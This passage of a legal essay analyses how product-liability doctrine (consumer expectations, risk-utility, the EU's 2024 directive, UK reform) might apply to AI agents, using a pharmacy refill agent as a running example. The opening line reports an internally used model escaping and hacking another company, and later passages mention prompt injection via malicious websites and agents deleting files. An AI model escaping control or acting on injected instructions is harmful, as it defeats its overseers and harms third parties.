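Internal use may matter most for agents. Many people in the industry expect some of the most serious risks to come from models that companies use internally, and one such model has already escaped and hacked another company. A developer can also have an agent deal with the public without giving anyone a copy.

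Courts could define distribution more broadly. California extended strict liability to companies that lease out goods, and *Ameer* did not require a sale. But Ramakrishnan warns that extending the definition to noncommercial releases would have side effects, because product law holds everyone in the chain of distribution liable. A hobbyist who downloads a free model and puts it in an app could become liable for a defect that the original developer created. Judges could make an exception for hobbyists, but each exception would make the law less predictable.

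Even when a company sells the agent, product liability does not cover every harm. If employees who review suspicious activity overlook a customer's misuse, and no redesign could have replaced their review, Ramakrishnan would again apply negligence.

Under these limits, patients harmed by the same mistake in the refill example could have different legal claims. If a software company sells the agent to a pharmacy chain, an injured patient can try to sue the software company under product law. If the chain builds the agent and runs it in its own back office, it hasn't distributed the agent, and the patient probably needs to show that someone was careless. The result might change again if the chain put the agent in an app for patients to download, since Lyft also built its app to deliver its own service.

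## The consumer-expectations test in America and Europe

If an AI agent counts as a product, a court still has to decide whether it was defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product's design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. An agent can fail this test through a simple mistake, such as sending a pharmacy customer the wrong drug, because consumers don't expect that to happen. The test is less clear when the technology is new, when the victim never chose to use it, or when the company warned that it makes mistakes. European courts use a similar test but ask what safety people are *entitled* to expect, and a new directive applies that test to software put on the market after 8 December 2026.

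### From whiskey to car wheels

Under the official comments to section 402A, the 1965 rule on strict liability, a product is "unreasonably dangerous" if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect, given what the community generally knows about it. Good whiskey is not defective, since everyone knows that it makes people drunk, but whiskey containing a dangerous amount of fusel oil is defective because drinkers don't expect it to poison them.

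The test is harder to apply to complicated designs. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader when the load began to tip. He scrambled out, and a piece of falling lumber hit him. The California Supreme Court gave plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect. They could show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way, or rely on the comparison of risks and benefits. Consumer expectations therefore became a minimum in California, and a design that met them could still be defective.

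The same court narrowed the test in *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994). Soule's Camaro collided with another car, and a front wheel broke loose and crushed the floor into her ankles. A jury that had been told to consider consumer expectations awarded her $1.65 million. The court held that plaintiffs may use the test only when people know from everyday experience what minimum safety to expect. Ordinary drivers know that a car shouldn't explode at a stoplight or lose its brakes on the way out of the dealership, but they don't know how a wheel assembly should behave in a collision at a particular angle. The jury instruction was therefore wrong, but General Motors still lost because the court thought the error had made no difference to the verdict.

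Where the test applies, it helps plaintiffs a great deal. They don't need to propose a safer design or pay experts to criticise the existing one. The company can't defend itself with expert evidence that the design was a sensible compromise.

### What would a patient expect from the refill agent?

The agent in the refill example causes one serious injury in every 1.25 million refills, and competent pharmacists cause one in every 500,000. If patients expect the agent to be as safe as a pharmacist, it seems to pass the test easily. If they expect a machine that doesn't make mistakes, all 8 of the agent's yearly injuries are evidence of a defect, and the developer could owe $8 million a year.

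Patients probably don't have either expectation in such a precise form. Hardly anyone could say whether one injury in 500,000 refills is good or bad. But patients do expect the bottle to contain the drug their doctor prescribed, whether a person or a machine fills it. A jury that starts from the single refill would probably find that the wrong sedative fell below expectations, much as an exploding bottle surprises a customer however rarely bottles explode. A jury that starts from the agent's yearly record would probably find that the agent met expectations.

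Whether the consumer-expectations test applies also depends on the kind of mistake. Sending the wrong drug is like the brakes that fail outside the dealership. But if the agent renews the right drug and misses a rare interaction with another medicine, the plaintiff would have to use the risk-benefit test under *Soule*, because patients have no everyday experience of how often a careful system should catch that.

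Another problem arises if a pharmacy chain buys the agent, because the chain may have studied the error rates before signing the contract. *Soule* allows expert evidence about what a specialised group of users expects. A developer could therefore argue that the relevant consumer is the chain, which expected about 8 injuries, and 8 occurred. This argument seems weak if the patient deals with the agent directly, but stronger if the agent is used in the back office and the patient never knows it exists.

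### New technology, bystanders and warnings

California's airbag cases show how the test works when a technology is fairly new. In *Pruitt v. General Motors Corp.* (1999), an appeals court refused to apply the test to an airbag that injured a driver in a low-speed collision, because most people have no experience of airbags going off. In *McCabe v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2002), another appeals court thought the test could apply to an airbag that allegedly failed to open in a frontal crash, because people who had never seen an airbag inflate could still expect it to inflate when they needed it.

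Failures by AI agents probably divide in the same way. Even a new user who asks an agent to book one flight expects it not to book forty, but may have no settled view about how well it should resist a hidden instruction on a malicious website. Expectations can also change quickly. If agents become known for deleting files, people will expect it, and under section 402A's reasoning about whiskey, a well-known danger is less likely to be a defect. It would be odd if an industry could lower its own legal standard by making enough mistakes, which is a good reason to keep a second test alongside consumer expectations.

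The test is also difficult to apply to bystanders, who never formed any expectation about the product. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued the manufacturers of the ammonium nitrate fertiliser used in the bomb, arguing that additives could have made the fertiliser harder to detonate. The federal appeals court considered the expectations of the ordinary consumer of fertiliser, a farmer, rather than those of the victims, and held that the fertiliser was no more dangerous than a farmer would expect.

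A pedestrian hit by a patient who had taken the wrong sedative would have a stronger claim than the bombing victims, because the patient didn't expect that sedative either. But the reasoning in *Gaines-Tabb* could defeat a bystander's claim if an agent harms the bystander while working as its buyer wants. The Australian's gym agent, if it did what Axios reported, served its user fairly well. California law has been more favorable to bystanders. In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.* (1969), the state's Supreme Court reasoned that bystanders deserve more protection than buyers, if anything, because they cannot inspect the product or choose a safer one.

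Companies can also change expectations by giving warnings. Under the comments to section 402A, a seller may assume that people will read and follow a warning, and a product that is safe when used as the warning directs is not defective. A warning that tells patients to compare the pill with a photograph can help them catch the wrong drug, but a notice that the agent "may make mistakes" mainly shifts the losses from those mistakes to the patient. Under the stricter 1998 restatement, a warning does not excuse a company from adopting a reasonable safer design.

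### The malfunction rule and the "perfection tax"

When a product obviously fails but nobody can find out why, section 3 of the 1998 restatement lets a jury infer a defect without identifying it. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and it must not have resulted solely from other causes. In one of the restatement's illustrations, the seat of a nearly new car collapses while the driver waits at a red light. The rule is the product version of the inference that helped Gladys Escola after the bottle exploded in her hand. It could help people harmed by AI agents, since even the developer may be unable to trace a bad decision to its cause.

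Mark Geistfeld, a New York University law professor and reporter for the American Law Institute's project on AI liability, argues in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (July 2026) that the rule would work badly for AI. The argument starts from the 1998 restatement's view that a product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from what the manufacturer plainly intended. Because nearly all malfunctions of physical goods come from manufacturing defects, the restatement defines malfunctions by the manufacturer's intention too.

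This works for an airbag, which its manufacturer intends to open when sensors detect certain physical conditions. If the airbag follows that specification and a passenger is hurt anyway, it has not malfunctioned. The passenger can still challenge the design, but has to prove that it was bad.

Geistfeld argues that AI safety measures have a different structure, because developers typically write them as outcomes to avoid, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". The developer then intends the safe outcome itself, so every crash departs from that intention and is a malfunction, however carefully the developer designed the system and even if the crash was unavoidable. Geistfeld calls the result a "perfection tax", since a company that adds a safety measure becomes strictly liable whenever the measure fails.

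Geistfeld would solve the problem by returning to what section 402A originally meant. He builds on historical work by the torts scholar Michael Green to argue that the section was based on a warranty, a kind of promise that a product will perform as safely as consumers expect. Most lawyers assume instead that its drafters had manufacturing defects in mind. A seller who breaks a warranty is liable even if it was careful. Contract warranties come with restrictions, such as the prompt-notice requirement that the manufacturer tried to use against William Greenman, but the warranty that Geistfeld finds in section 402A belongs to tort law and has none of them.

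On this reading, a court would ask whether a safety measure performed more dangerously than consumers expected, not whether it performed as the developer intended. Consumers adequately warned of a system's inherent dangers don't expect it to remove every risk, so an accident alone would not prove a malfunction. The 8 injuries would not automatically make the refill agent's developer liable if it clearly disclosed the remaining risk.

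Strict liability does not clearly follow from "do not crash." Carmakers also intend brakes to prevent crashes, but courts don't treat every crash as a brake malfunction. A judge could treat "do not crash" as the aim and the trained model as the design for achieving it. An accident by a model that works as trained would then raise a question about the design. Section 3 also requires an accident of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and if the best agents still make occasional mistakes, one mistake is not strong evidence of a defect. Geistfeld's concern seems more realistic for specific instructions. If a developer tells its agent never to renew a certain sedative for patients taking opioids and the agent does it anyway, "malfunction" is a natural description, but making the company pay in that case looks much like the ordinary rule for cracked bottles.

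The tax also may not discourage safety. Suppose the refill developer has to pay for all 8 injuries. Fix A costs $1 million and prevents 5 of them, so adding it saves the developer $4 million overall. Strict liability discourages a safety measure only if the measure creates liability the developer would otherwise avoid. This could happen if the developer already had Fix A and owed nothing for the remaining 3 injuries. If another safeguard prevented one of them but turned the other two into malfunctions, the developer might prefer to leave the safeguard out.

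The proposed solution has a drawback too, because it relies heavily on warnings. A pedestrian never sees the warning, and a hospital patient may see it too late to refuse. If a general disclaimer were enough, developers could easily escape this form of liability, so a lot depends on how detailed a warning must be for courts to consider it adequate.

### What people are entitled to expect in Europe

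The European Union's first product liability directive, from 1985, and its successor both treat a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The word "entitled" lets a judge decide what the public may reasonably demand, regardless of what people actually expect, so an industry with a bad reputation can't rely as easily on low expectations.

Judges have still disagreed about unavoidable risks. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English court considered claims by people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood was infected but at first had no way to test for the virus. The judge held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood, even though the blood service could not have avoided the infections. In *Wilkes v DePuy International* (2016), about an artificial hip that broke, another English judge rejected that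 approach and held that courts could consider whether a risk was avoidable and what benefits came with it. An AI agent's occasional errors resemble the infected blood, since developers know that some will happen but not which ones. Under the blood ruling, the refill agent could be defective even if no pharmacist or machine could do better.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 law and settles several questions that American courts are still arguing about. Its definition of a product includes software. A recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start, adds that a developer of AI systems should count as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes. A business that sells someone else's agent under its own name also counts as a manufacturer. The directive covers software supplied free of charge in the course of business, but it exempts free and open-source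 software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity.

The directive also covers some agents that were never sold. Its definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use, and liability can arise when a company first uses a product commercially. The directive therefore seems to cover a pharmacy chain that builds a refill agent for its own back office. American product law probably does not cover the chain in that case.

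Article 7 requires a court to consider all the circumstances when it decides whether a product is defective. Several of the factors it lists matter for agents:

- **Learning after sale.** The court considers how any ability to keep learning or acquire new features affects the product. If a refill agent learns a dangerous shortcut from busy pharmacists, the developer can't simply reply that it was safe on delivery.
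- **Continuing control.** The court looks at the time when the product left the manufacturer's control. A developer that can still send updates keeps control, so the relevant period may run for years after the sale.
- **Other products.** The court considers the foreseeable effect of products used together with this one, such as the pharmacy database that an agent reads.
- **The users.** The court considers the specific needs of the intended users. The EU's Court of Justice held under the old directive, in a 2015 case about pacemakers, that patients who depend on such devices may expect an especially high level of safety.
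- **Protective products.** If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, the court considers any failure to fulfil that purpose.

The last factor comes close to what Geistfeld fears. If a company sells a filter to block dangerous prescriptions, each one the filter misses would count against the company. But a court would weigh the failure alongside many other circumstances, so it doesn't automatically prove a defect. Article 7 also protects companies that improve their products, since a court can't call an older version defective only because a better one exists.

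The directive covers any natural person who suffers damage, including the pedestrian, and a company can't exclude its liability by contract. But the directive compensates only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. It covers financial losses that follow from such damage, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand is therefore liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent loses the customer's savings.

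### Proving a defect without seeing inside the model

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive makes this easier in two ways, starting with access to evidence. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Judges can protect trade secrets and can require the company to present the material in an understandable form. A patient who received the wrong sedative could ask for the agent's logs and test results. Such an order would be less unusual in the United States, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes court-ordered disclosure as a significant change for countries where parties have traditionally had little right to see each other's documents.

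The directive also requires courts to presume some of the facts a claimant would otherwise have to prove:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
| --- | --- |
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect |
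| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | That the defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. In the refill example, a patient who got the wrong drug could probably rely on the presumption for obvious malfunction. The developer might answer that a doctor had entered the wrong prescription, or that the agent injures fewer people than pharmacists do. The directive leaves open how much that comparison with pharmacists should count.

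Businesses worry most about the presumptions for complex products. The European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the European Commission for guidance on them, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. Countries may also apply them differently. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could help claimants but might conflict with the directive's ban on stricter or weaker national rules.

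A company can escape liability for a defective product by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This development-risk defence brings back some of the foreseeability that strict liability was supposed to remove, but it isn't enough for the company to show that its own engineers missed the problem. In the blood case, the judge refused the defence because the blood service knew about the general risk, even though it couldn't identify the infected bags. If courts follow that reasoning, developers will find it hard to use the defence for mistakes that AI agents are known to make. It would be more useful for a new kind of failure that no available test could have revealed.

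For software, the period of relevant knowledge continues for as long as the manufacturer keeps control. A developer that still has control also can't escape liability by proving that the defect appeared after the sale, if an update or the lack of an update necessary for safety caused it. Suppose the refill developer releases its agent in January, learns in June that Fix A would prevent serious injuries, and doesn't install it. A patient injured in September could rely on the missing update in a claim against the developer.

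Countries may also restrict the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. An undiscoverable failure could therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

### Which countries are ready

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and all 27 member states have to pass theirs by 9 December 2026. Most were not close in August, when Reed Smith reviewed their progress:

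| Status in August 2026 | Countries |
| --- | --- |
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since joined the first group. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. At least four countries had therefore finished by early December. Austria's justice ministry submitted a draft to parliament in October, but there was still no government bill on 4 December. The Netherlands and Slovakia were aiming to adopt their laws in the autumn.

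Under general EU law, an individual usually can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. A patient in a country that is late to write the directive into national law may therefore have to rely on the old national statute, although judges must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can. Products put on the market before 9 December stay under the old rules everywhere.

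The EU has modernised its product standard but not its person standard. In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault had led to harm from an AI system. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Claims based on carelessness, including many for lost money, therefore still depend on each country's rules.

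Some politicians want the proposal back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in an October 2026 debate. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, was enough. The Act can help a victim prove a defect, since breaking a mandatory safety rule triggers one of the presumptions, but it doesn't replace a negligence claim against a company that broke no such rule.

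### The United Kingdom

The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 is based on the old European directive and still uses its test. A product is defective if it is less safe than "persons generally are entitled to expect" (quoted from the Act by Legal 500, a legal guide). Legal 500's *The Evolving Landscape of Product Liability Across the UK and EU* explains that British courts judge this objectively and consider the risks when the company supplied the product, without hindsight. This test suits a product that stays the same after it is supplied, such as a kettle, better than an AI agent that changes every month.

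The Act covers AI built into a physical product, but it is unclear whether it covers software alone. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* gives the example of an AI system on a CD-ROM, which the Act would cover. A downloaded agent might not be covered, even though supplying it on a disc would make it no more dangerous. People whom the Act doesn't help can still sue in negligence. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, considers English common law flexible enough to handle harm from AI.

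The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms to Parliament, is reviewing the Act. Its terms of reference, *Product Liability* (2025), call the Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. In October 2026 the commission opened a consultation on provisional reforms, summarised on its *Product liability* project page. The definition of a product would include software, AI systems and the design features of social media platforms. The commission also proposes a clearer framework for deciding what is defective, compensation for lost data, and a rebuttable presumption of defect where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. It would keep the existing defences but update them for digital products.

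The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to publish its final report late that year. Parliament would then have to act on it. But Northern Ireland has to implement the EU directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. A patient in Belfast could therefore gain a clear product claim against the developer of a downloaded agent well before a patient in Liverpool does.

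## The risk-utility test and the safer alternative design

Under the risk-utility test, a product's design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Courts usually decide this by comparing the design with a safer one that the company could have used. The refill agent would fail because its developer left out Fix A, which would have prevented $5 million of harm for $1 million. The agent already injures fewer patients than pharmacists do, but that doesn't affect this calculation. The AI LEAD Act, a proposed federal law, would apply the test to AI systems.

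### Two versions of the rule

Section 2(b) of the 1998 restatement contains the best-known version of the risk-utility test. The plaintiff must show that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and that leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe".

This rule is the Hand formula in different words, as Twerski and Henderson, the two law professors who led the drafting, have admitted. In *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009), they explain that they kept the word "negligence" out of the rule because many judges were attached to the language of strict liability. They didn't want to be remembered as "the guys who tried to kill strict products liability".

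California's jury instruction on risks and benefits, CACI 1204, is more favorable to plaintiffs because it puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. In the version Ramakrishnan reproduces, jurors consider the cost and disadvantages of a safer design, but the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that one existed.

The difference matters most when nobody can tell whether a fix would have worked. If experts can't agree whether more training would have stopped the agent from sending the wrong sedative, the patient loses under the Restatement but could win in California. Such cases may be common because the internal workings of models are hard to understand.

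### Fix A, Fix B and the pharmacists

| Design | Yearly cost of fixes | Yearly harm to patients | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent as it is | none | $8 million | $8 million |
| With Fix A | $1 million | $3 million | $4 million |
| With Fix A and Fix B | $5 million | $2 million | $7 million |

Fix A costs $1 million a year and cuts the injuries from 8 to 3, which saves $5 million, so leaving it out is a defect. Fix B costs another $4 million and prevents one more injury, which saves $1 million, so the developer doesn't have to add it. The developer would have to add Fix B if its price fell from 40 cents to less than 10 cents a refill, or if jurors valued the injury at more than $4 million.

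A lawyer for a patient whom only Fix B would have protected might propose both fixes as a package. The package costs $5 million and prevents $6 million of harm, so it looks worthwhile, but only because Fix A prevents much more harm than it costs. Courts can avoid this mistake by considering each fix separately.

These sums leave out the 20 injuries that pharmacists cause. Twerski and Henderson say the right comparison is marginal, between the product and a safer version of the same kind of product. A carmaker can't excuse a missing airbag by proving that its car is safer than a motorcycle. The developer could still compare its agent with pharmacists when arguing that the agent is "reasonably safe", since that phrase is vague. Herbosch thinks courts might consider how risky the activity is without AI, but not as the only benchmark.

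The test can also be more lenient than a comparison with people. Suppose another agent caused 30 injuries a year and nobody could make it safer at a reasonable price. It might pass even though it caused more injuries than the pharmacists. If someone later invented a cheap fix, the agent could fail, because the level of safety the test requires depends on which improvements are affordable.

A patient must also show that the missing fix would have prevented that patient's own injury. Fix A would have prevented five of the eight injuries. If nothing distinguishes the patients, each has a 62.5% chance of being one of the five, which is above the usual "more likely than not" standard. All eight might then recover $8 million in total, although Fix A would have prevented only $5 million of harm. Courts are often reluctant to rely on bare statistics, and with software they may not need to. If the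 developer kept good logs, an expert could rerun each refill with Fix A installed and see which mistakes disappear. This is much easier than restaging a car crash, although the expert might have to repeat each refill many times because a model can give different outputs for the same input.

### What is an alternative design for a trained model?

A safer alternative design for a ladder can be as simple as an added brace. For an AI agent, the alternatives range from changing one sentence in its instructions to using a different model, and some are much easier to prove than others.

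Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, is probably the easiest alternative design. Ramakrishnan accepts that the prompt is part of the design. If the prompt told the refill agent to put great weight on pleasing patients, and the agent renewed a dangerous drug because a patient insisted, the alternative design is a better prompt. It would cost almost nothing to write, and an expert with access to the agent could test it.

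A confirmation step is also easy to describe. Herbosch suggests that designs with better human oversight may be more feasible than retraining the model. The cost depends on how often the agent has to stop. If a pharmacist earning $60 an hour spent 15 seconds confirming each of the 10 million refills, the step would cost $2.5 million a year. Confirming only the riskiest 2% would cost $50,000, which would be worthwhile if it prevented one serious injury every 20 years. But people who constantly override warnings become less careful about the ones that matter, so a confirmation step may prevent fewer injuries than expected.

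The developer could also add a filter, such as a program that blocks sedatives for patients who take opioids. Such a filter is usually part of the product. Ramakrishnan describes a harder case, in which a developer uses one separate model to monitor all its systems for misuse, and the monitor never sends anything back to them. The monitor would be hard to call part of a product the developer sold, so product law might not cover its failures, though it would be strange for a victim's claim to depend on how the company had connected its computers.

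More safety training is harder to prove as an alternative because it can have side effects. Ramakrishnan gives the example of training an openly released model not to help anyone cause a pandemic, which would also make it less useful for legitimate biology. Courts expect plaintiffs to address such side effects. In *Smith v. Louisville Ladder Co.* (2001), a federal appeals court reversed a jury verdict because the plaintiff's expert had never evaluated the risks of the proposed design. An expert who proposes retraining the refill agent would need to consider whether the new version might refuse insulin refills.

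A plaintiff could instead point to a rival's model. Under the restatement's official comments, a product already on the market can be a reasonable alternative if it does much the same job at lower risk and comparable cost. If a competitor's similarly priced agent caused 3 injuries in 10 million refills, that would be strong evidence against an agent that caused 8. But the rival has to be a real substitute. In *Rose v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2008), a New York court held that "light" cigarettes were not a substitute for regular ones. A developer could likewise argue that a safer model is not a substitute if it can do much less. Herbosch thinks even a product without AI could count as an alternative, unless it lacks the advantages that made the AI product useful.

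### Was the alternative not to release it?

Some plaintiffs may argue that the developer shouldn't have released the agent at all. American courts have generally refused to condemn whole categories of products. Twerski and Henderson give the example of alcoholic drinks, which would be safer without alcohol but useless to the people who buy them. Courts have let legislatures decide whether to ban such products.

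Comment e of the restatement makes a narrow exception for designs that are "manifestly unreasonable" because they have little social value and are very dangerous. A court could find such a product defective even if nobody could make it safer. Twerski and Henderson say they added this comment under pressure from critics, and that no court relied on it to impose liability in the ten years that followed. Judge Guido Calabresi argued in a dissent that it might apply to Black Talon bullets, which exposed sharp claws on impact. Iowa's Supreme Court refused to apply it to a trampoline.

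A general-purpose agent has too many legitimate uses to fall within this exception. An agent sold specifically for harassing people would be a better candidate. A plaintiff has a more ordinary claim if the developer could have released a safer version by waiting two months. The safer version is then the alternative design, and the disadvantages of the delay count against that design.

### Can a company design something that it finds by training?

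Ramakrishnan's main objection to the test is that developers don't really design a model's weights. Training finds them through automated trial and error. Suppose a developer writes a perfectly good system prompt but tests too little and misses a dangerous tendency in the model. The patient's complaint is about the testing. Ramakrishnan thinks asking jurors about the cost of "an alternative design" would confuse them, or at best be a roundabout way of asking how much testing the developer should have done.

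Sharkey has defended product liability against a similar objection. Developers make choices about training settings, data cleaning and testing, and Sharkey argues that plaintiffs could cite any of these choices in a product claim. Ramakrishnan accepts this but argues that product law will sometimes distort how important the choices were.

A plaintiff can often turn a complaint about testing into one about design. A test doesn't make an agent safer by itself, so the patient has to explain what the developer would have changed after seeing the results. If the developer would have added a filter for sedatives, that filter is the alternative design, even though nobody wrote the weights by hand. The objection is much stronger when the test would have revealed a danger that nobody knew how to fix. The only safe response might then have been to delay or restrict the release, which is hard to describe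 as a design, so a negligence claim would fit better. The Judicial Council of California's instruction on careless product design, *CACI No. 1221. Negligence*, covers testing because jurors consider what the company should have known as well as what it did know.

### Hindsight and later fixes

Most American courts judge a design by the information available when the company sold the product, according to Twerski and Henderson. A few are stricter. New Mexico's jury instructions, published by NMOneSource, allow jurors to find a product defective even if the supplier could not have known about the risk. The State Bar of Arizona notes that Arizona uses a "hindsight test" for strict liability, except in claims about warnings.

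Companies may also argue that a safer design wasn't technically possible at the time, which lawyers call a state-of-the-art defence. Under a jury charge from New Jersey Courts, a company wins if it proves this. If a safer design was possible, jurors must still decide whether it was reasonable and whether the product was unsafe without it. Fix B, for example, was possible but too expensive to be reasonable.

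A patient could argue that each update to an agent is a new product, which the court should judge by what was known at the time of the update. If American courts agreed, the result would be similar to the EU directive's rule on continuing control.

Developers also often patch a problem soon after an accident. In federal courts, plaintiffs generally can't use the patch to prove that the original design was defective, although they can use it to show that the fix was feasible if the company denies this. California's state courts allow the patch as evidence of a defect in strict liability cases.

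### The cost of proving that a safer design would have worked

Plaintiffs don't always need an expert to show that a safer design was possible. The restatement's comments give the example of a soft toy with hard plastic buttons that a child could pull off and choke on. A layperson can see that the buttons should be harder to remove. A layperson can also see that a refill agent should check the drug's name against the prescription.

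Most claims about AI will be less obvious, and judges can exclude experts who haven't tested their ideas. In a case against the lighter manufacturer BIC, a federal judge in New York rejected a proposed childproof design because the expert hadn't tested it, and the company won without a trial. In *Vautour v. Body Masters Sports Industries* (2001), the New Hampshire Supreme Court refused to require plaintiffs to prove an alternative design because it thought the burden too heavy.

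The burden of proving a safer alternative design could vary widely between AI cases. An expert might test a new system prompt in a few days, but retraining a large model could cost more than a $1 million injury claim is worth. The plaintiff may also need a court order to access the model. People with small claims often won't be able to afford this unless many of them sue together, which is easier when they all used the same agent.

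### Is bad training data a manufacturing defect?

Herbosch proposes a way to avoid the alternative-design requirement in some cases. A court could define the product as only the finished set of parameters that turns inputs into outputs, instead of including the whole process that created the model. The training data would then resemble a component used in manufacturing, such as steel, instead of being part of the design. If the data was bad, the developer would be strictly liable for the resulting harm, however carefully it had chosen the data.

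Suppose a corrupted file listed one sedative at ten times the correct dose, and the refill agent learned the wrong number. Under this proposal, an injured patient wouldn't have to show that the developer could have found the error at a reasonable cost.

The proposal fits this example fairly well. Every copy of the agent contains the same mistake, so none differs from the others. But under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1202. Strict Liability* (2025), a departure from the company's own specifications is also a manufacturing defect. If the developer specified training only on verified doses, the corrupted file departed from that specification.

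The proposal works less well if the developer deliberately trained on unreliable websites to save money, because the model then turned out as the developer intended. The complaint is about a bad decision that affected every copy, which is the kind of problem design-defect law is meant to address. A company might also escape strict liability by writing vague specifications for its data. Even if some of the data was wrong, the patient would still have to prove that it caused the mistake, which may be very difficult when a model has learned from billions of documents.

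Herbosch acknowledges that no established case law supports the idea and that AI systems also make mistakes for other reasons. The idea could be useful for clear errors in the data, but most claims would probably still depend on the tests for design defects.

### Judging the whole fleet

A victim of a self-driving car crash may struggle to show that the developer should have anticipated and tested for that particular crash, because roads, weather and other drivers can combine in too many ways. In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Geistfeld proposed judging these cars by the tested performance of the whole fleet. The same software drives every car, so a single crash is weak evidence of whether the software is reasonably safe. If testing before sale showed that the fleet was safe enough, and the manufacturer warned buyers about the remaining risk, a crash by a properly working car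 would not prove a defect. The manufacturer would still be liable for problems such as broken hardware and programming errors.

The refill example already uses fleet figures, since nobody could calculate the value of Fix A from a single injury. But fleet performance seems more useful for comparing designs than as a pass mark. Suppose all 8 injured patients had kidney disease, and a cheap check of kidney function would have protected them. The agent's excellent average wouldn't justify leaving out the check. Fleet figures are also harder to interpret for a general agent than for a car, because one customer may use the agent to book flights and another to manage a hospital's records.

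### The argument over the two design tests

Twerski and Henderson consider the consumer-expectations test unworkable for most design claims. They argue that consumers often have no clear idea how safe a product should be, and that different consumers may have incompatible expectations. They also object that a company can lose even though its design prevents more injuries than the alternative. In *Bresnahan v. Chrysler Corp.* (1995), a California appeals court let a driver injured by an airbag rely on consumer expectations and held that evidence of airbags' effectiveness was irrelevant. A developer in the same position couldn't defend its agent by showing how many mistakes the agent had prevented.

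The consumer-expectations test can also be too easy on companies. In *Halliday v. Sturm, Ruger & Co.* (2002), a three-year-old boy found his father's handgun, loaded it and killed himself. His family proposed several designs that would have made the gun harder for a young child to fire. Maryland's highest court rejected the claim because the gun had worked as any consumer would expect.

Supporters of the consumer-expectations test reply that the risk-utility test is unfair to injured people. The law professor Frank Vandall argued that requiring a safer design "contravenes the foundational policies of products liability law", as the law firm Bradley (2014) reports. Plaintiff Magazine's *Products-liability jury instructions* argues that weighing a product's pros and cons in the abstract leads jurors to think about negligence, when liability is supposed to be strict.

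Twerski and Henderson reviewed every state's law in early 2009 and found several approaches:

| Approach | Where courts used it in 2009 |
| --- | --- |
| The plaintiff must prove a reasonable alternative design | 25 jurisdictions, including Georgia, Massachusetts, Michigan, New Jersey and Texas |
| Risk-utility, with an alternative design officially just one factor | States such as Colorado, Illinois, Nevada and New Hampshire |
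| The plaintiff can use either test | 11 jurisdictions, including Arizona, California, Connecticut, Florida and Washington |
| Consumer expectations only | Kansas, Maryland, Nebraska, Oklahoma and Wisconsin |
| Jurors decide whether the product is "unreasonably dangerous", without either test | Missouri |

Some states have since changed which test they use. Wisconsin's legislature adopted the alternative-design requirement in 2011, while Nevada's Supreme Court chose the consumer-expectations test in 2017. Florida has kept both tests in its standard jury instructions, according to the Florida Supreme Court.

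This count is hard to reconcile with Sharkey's view that few courts have adopted the restatement's requirement. The difference arises partly because Twerski and Henderson look at who wins as well as what judges say. They argue that even in states that formally reject the requirement, plaintiffs almost never get an ordinary design claim to a jury without evidence of a safer design. But a good lawyer who has such evidence will present it whether or not the law requires it, so this pattern doesn't prove that judges insist on it. They also mention a Florida smoker who won a verdict based on consumer expectations without such evidence. Twerski and Henderson wrote the restatement's rule and may be inclined to see support for it. Still, in nearly every state, anyone suing over an AI agent's design would be wise to have a safer design ready to present.

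### Which test is stricter for AI agents?

The risk-utility test is stricter than the consumer-expectations test for technical or well-known dangers that would be cheap to fix, but less strict for simple mistakes that would be expensive to prevent.

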